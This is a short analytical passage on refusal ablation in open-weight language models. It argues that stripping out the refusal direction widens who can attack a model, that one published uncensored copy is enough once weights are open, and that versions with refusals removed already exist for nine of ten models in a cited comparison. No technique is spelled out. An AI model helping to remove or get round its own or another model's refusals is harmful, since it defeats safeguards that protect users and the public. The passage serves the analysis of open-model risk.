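People who could not assemble a set of harmful training examples can still ablate refusal, which widens the group of possible attackers. But when a model's weights are open, only one attacker has to succeed, because everyone else can download the result. Other people had already published versions of nine of the ten original models in Young's comparison with the refusals removed. Making the refusal direction harder to find may delay the first such version, but it cannot protect a model after one is published.
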